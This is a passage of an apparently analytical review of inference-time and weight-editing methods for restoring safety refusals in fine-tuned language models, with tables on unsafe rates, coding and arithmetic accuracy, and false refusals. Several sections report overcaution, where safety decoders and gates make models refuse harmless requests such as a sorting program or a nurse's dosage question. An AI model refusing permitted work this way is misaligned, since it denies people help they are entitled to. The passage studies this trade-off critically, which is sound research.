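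The average unsafe rate was 0.802 for the code model, 0.471 for the mathematics model and 0.083 for the medical model, although the medical model's four published rates average 0.109. Meta's own chat model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, scored 0.030. Some of the specialised models may have started from a base model that already lacked refusals, so these gaps may overstate the damage from specialisation. Wu and colleagues also measured the effect more cleanly by starting from the chat model and training an adapter on conversations about code, which raised its unsafe rate from 0.030 to 0.273.

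Specialising a model for another task does not always weaken its safety behaviour. In *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that a medical version of Llama-2-7B-chat still refused all 100 harmful requests in an ordinary test.

A model that seems to have lost its refusals may also still be able to refuse. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), forcing fine-tuned models to begin with "I'm sorry" greatly reduced unsafe answers, although the phrase itself contains no knowledge about safety. This is encouraging for decoding-time methods, but a decoder that began every answer this way would also refuse harmless requests. Retraining can also need few examples. In the same paper, ten safety examples were enough to restore refusals after training on 100 harmless examples, and 50 were enough after training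 on 5,000.

### SafeDecoding and safety reminders

SafeDecoding mixes the model's next-token probabilities with those of a safety expert, usually a copy of the same model with an adapter trained for safety. Shen, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron*, write the rule as

new probability = model's probability + α × (expert's probability − model's probability).

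Suppose a code model would begin its answer to a harmful request with "Here" 80% of the time and "Sorry" 10% of the time, and the expert's probabilities are the reverse. With α = 0.6, "Here" falls to 38% and "Sorry" rises to 52%. The same arithmetic applies to harmless requests, so when a user asks for a sorting program, the expert may replace a correct token with a worse one.

A safety reminder is a fixed instruction about safe behaviour added to every prompt. It is simpler because it needs no second model or training.

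Wu and colleagues tried both methods on the code model and report that SafeDecoding cut the average unsafe rate from 0.631 to 0.497 and the reminder cut it to 0.277. These figures do not match the rest of their paper. Their main results give the untreated model a rate of 0.802, and 0.631 is SafeDecoding's rate on one of the four datasets, so they may have copied the wrong number. The published rates for the four datasets average 0.477 for SafeDecoding and 0.264 for the reminder. The table uses these recalculated averages and adds EnchTable, the paper's own method, and two versions of DPO retraining. HumanEval Plus contains the same problems as HumanEval with stricter tests.

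| Method | HumanEval | HumanEval Plus | Average unsafe rate | Training or editing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated code model | 0.695 | 0.652 | 0.802 | none |
| SafeDecoding | 0.543 | 0.518 | 0.477 | not given |
| Safety reminder | 0.445 | 0.421 | 0.264 | none |
| DPO, all weights | 0.622 | 0.579 | 0.256 | 302 minutes |
| DPO, adapter only | 0.659 | 0.640 | 0.526 | 154 minutes |
| EnchTable | 0.665 | 0.628 | 0.046 | 7 minutes |

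Both decoding methods made the model safer but much worse at coding. It solved 114 of the 164 HumanEval problems without either method, 89 with SafeDecoding, and 73 with the reminder.

DPO was not clearly better at restoring safety. The reminder made the model about as safe as full DPO did, but far less useful. SafeDecoding made the model slightly safer than DPO with an adapter did, but less useful.

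### Editing the weights instead

EnchTable takes the difference in weights between a safe chat model and a copy that has lost its safety training, shrinks it where it would interfere with the specialist skill, and adds the result to the specialised model. Full DPO took about 46 times as long as this edit and used four GPUs instead of one. The method requires access to the weights and an aligned model with the same architecture.

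Wu and colleagues compared their own method with others that may not have performed as well as they could. The appendix with the decoding results gives no settings for SafeDecoding and does not identify its expert model. The DPO runs used 20,000 examples from HH-RLHF, although a small set of safety examples might have worked better.

RESTA and TSVM, two older weight-editing methods in which the researchers had no stake, reached unsafe rates of 0.020 and 0.014 on the same code model. Their average usefulness was about 0.62, compared with 0.53 for SafeDecoding. Weight editing's advantage over these two decoding methods therefore does not depend on EnchTable.

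Weight editing can also fail badly. RESTA raised the medical model's unsafe rate to 0.233, and TSVM left a Qwen-family code model unable to solve any HumanEval problems. EnchTable avoided such failures, but it only lowered a Mistral-family model's unsafe rate from 0.648 to 0.150. The conference reviewers noted that tuning EnchTable's settings could take substantial resources and that the evaluation could have included more tasks and newer models.

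Chhabra and colleagues also prefer editing a model's weights to steering it during generation, which they say tends to cause more false refusals and adds computation. Yet they prove that their edit is equivalent to a form of steering that pushes the model's internal activations towards refusal, more strongly when the input resembles harmful requests. Because the edit is stored in the weights, it avoids the extra computation at every token.

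### Intervening only when the models disagree

SafeDecoding also damages useful skills in general chat models. Shen and colleagues measured this damage on GSM8K and developed a more selective version. Before writing, the model rates the risk of the prompt, which sets α to 0.9 or 0.1. During writing, the decoder adds up the disagreement between the model and the safety expert, gradually giving older disagreement less weight, and mixes their probabilities only when the total crosses a threshold. The expert is a small model from the same family, so one trained expert can serve several larger models.

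The table shows GSM8K accuracy and, in the last two columns, performance on harmless requests that look harmful. Higher scores in those two columns mean fewer mistaken refusals. All figures are percentages.

| Model | GSM8K, untreated | SafeDecoding | Reminder | Selective | Harmless requests, untreated | Selective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 21.5 | 10.5 | 11.4 | 17.8 | 79.2 | 65.0 |
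| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 81.5 | 68.7 | 69.1 | 78.8 | 22.0 | 16.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 93.2 | 82.3 | 92.8 | 93.3 | 60.0 | 45.1 |

Averaged over six adversarial tests, the share of harmful answers fell from 76.5% to 4.9% for Vicuna, from 27.3% to 2.4% for Llama and from 6.7% to 2.0% for Qwen. The selective method also preserved most of the arithmetic ability that SafeDecoding lost. But all three models rejected more harmless requests, despite the paper's claim that safety improved without increasing false rejections.

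Shen and colleagues acknowledge that differences in tokenisation limit transfer between model families, so each family needs its own expert. *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding* (2025), an earlier method that uses a small safety expert, also requires a shared vocabulary.

### Deriving the weight on harm

Mixing methods set no explicit limit on harm, so someone has to choose a mixing strength and then test how safe the result is. Constrained methods set a limit first and then look for the most helpful answers within it. *Safety Game* (2025), for example, chooses among candidate answers under a hard cap on risk, measured relative to a safe default reply.

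Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, use two scorers, one for helpfulness and one for harm. Their aim is to maximise average helpfulness, minus the usual KL penalty, while keeping average harm within a budget. A standard result in optimisation turns this problem into one with a single score,

helpfulness − λ × harm,

where λ is the weight on harm. For any given λ, the best policy follows from the formula behind RLHF, with this score in place of the reward. As λ rises, the policy's average harm can only fall or stay the same. A simple search can therefore find the smallest λ that meets the budget.

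Suppose a model has three possible answers to a question. It refuses with probability 0.3, gives careful advice with probability 0.3 and gives dangerous advice with probability 0.4. Their helpfulness scores are 0, 1 and 2, and their harm scores are 0, 0 and 1. With β = 1 and no weight on harm (λ = 0), the probability of dangerous advice under the formula is 73%. This falls to 49% with λ = 1 and to 26% with λ = 2. If the budget allows an average harm of 0.2, the right λ is about 2.36. The model then gives careful advice 58% of the time and refuses 22% of the time.

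For real models, Chittepu and colleagues estimated λ from 2,000 prompts with 20 sampled answers each. They repeated the estimate on 10,000 resamples of this data, which took about two minutes, and used a value near the top of the resulting range as a precaution. Best-of-20 then picked the answer with the highest combined score.

Someone still has to choose the budget, in the harm scorer's units. The budget limits the average harm over all prompts, so a few very harmful answers can remain if most of the others are safe. The derivation assumes the exponential formula, which best-of-N does not follow exactly, so the best evidence that the method stays within budget is the measured harm. In tests on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, measured harm stayed below every feasible limit.

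### The comparison with Safe RLHF

Safe RLHF imposes the same kind of constraint during fine-tuning, so it is a suitable comparison. Chittepu and colleagues compared the methods on 1,024 prompts with the 3-billion-parameter Llama model. Safe RLHF had the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness, as measured by separate scoring models. Best-of-20 with the derived weight was the best of the inference-time methods. Its responses were more helpful than those of SafeDPO, a simpler fine-tuning method, and about as harmless.

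GPT-4o-mini also ranked Safe RLHF first and rated best-of-20 about level with SafeDPO. But its ratings of best-of-20 hardly changed with λ, even when λ was zero. Chittepu and colleagues attribute this to the judge's tendency to conflate helpfulness and harmlessness, since its ratings of the two had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the scoring models. That explanation is reasonable, but it means the evidence that deriving λ helps comes from only one set of automatic scorers.

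Methods that applied the combined score at every token did worse. By the scoring models' measure, they were less helpful, though also less harmful, than the model before any safety treatment. λ is calculated for complete answers, so it gives these methods no guarantee about average harm.

Coverage sets a limit here too. On the harm scale, where lower is safer, best-of-20 with no weight on harm averaged −3.50. Meeting a harm budget of −4.00 required a weight (λ) of about 0.6, meeting −4.50 required 17.4, and no weight was enough to reach −5.00.

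Nobody has reported results for this method on the specialised models that Wu and colleagues used. Their code model gave unsafe answers to 92.4% of the questions in one dataset. If every answer had a 92.4% chance of being unsafe, 20 draws would include a safe answer for only 79% of the questions. That share would be lower if the risk varied between questions.

The effect on coding skill is also unknown. Answers to an ordinary programming request should all receive similar harm scores, so the constraint itself should do little damage. The choice would then depend on the helpfulness scorer, and in Xiong and colleagues' experiment, a general reward model often chose badly among programs.

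### A separate gate for each specialised model

Shi and colleagues' safety experiment with mixed models blended two sets of preferences in every answer. *HyperSafe* (Aliev, Hinojosa and colleagues, 2026) instead decides once per prompt whether to refuse. A small side network reads the specialised model's internal activations and estimates whether the prompt is harmful. If so, the system refuses. Otherwise, the specialised model answers with its weights and decoding unchanged.

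The side network adds 3 to 4% to the number of weights. A second network generates the side network in under a minute from the specialised model's activations on 50 sample prompts. Training this generator requires harmful examples and a collection of fine-tuned models, but it can then generate side networks for new specialised versions of the same starting model.

Aliev and colleagues tested the method on versions of Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B fine-tuned for 12 tasks held out from the generator's training. Fine-tuning had raised the average rate of harmful answers to between 19% and 31%, depending on the model family and the benchmark. The gate brought the rate below 1% for every specialised model. Average task accuracy fell only from 69.3% to 68.5% for Llama and from 73.0% to 72.8% for Qwen. OneShot, which repairs a model by fine-tuning it on a single safety example, reduced accuracy to 54.0%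 for Llama and 66.6% for Qwen.

This is much better evidence for inference-time safety than the results for SafeDecoding, because it covers many specialised models and they keep most of their skill. The size of the improvement is less certain for some tasks. For what appears to be the same untreated science model, the paper gives harmful rates of 41.7% in one table and 8.6% in another.

The gate also refuses some harmless prompts, which the averages don't show. Since it leaves the model's other answers unchanged, lost accuracy should come mainly from these refusals. On a news classification task, Llama's accuracy fell from 94.1% to 90.6%, which suggests that the gate blocked about 4% of the articles the model would have classified correctly. The tests did not include a benchmark of harmless requests that look dangerous, such as a nurse's question about a fatal dose. A medical model could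 lose much more accuracy on such requests.
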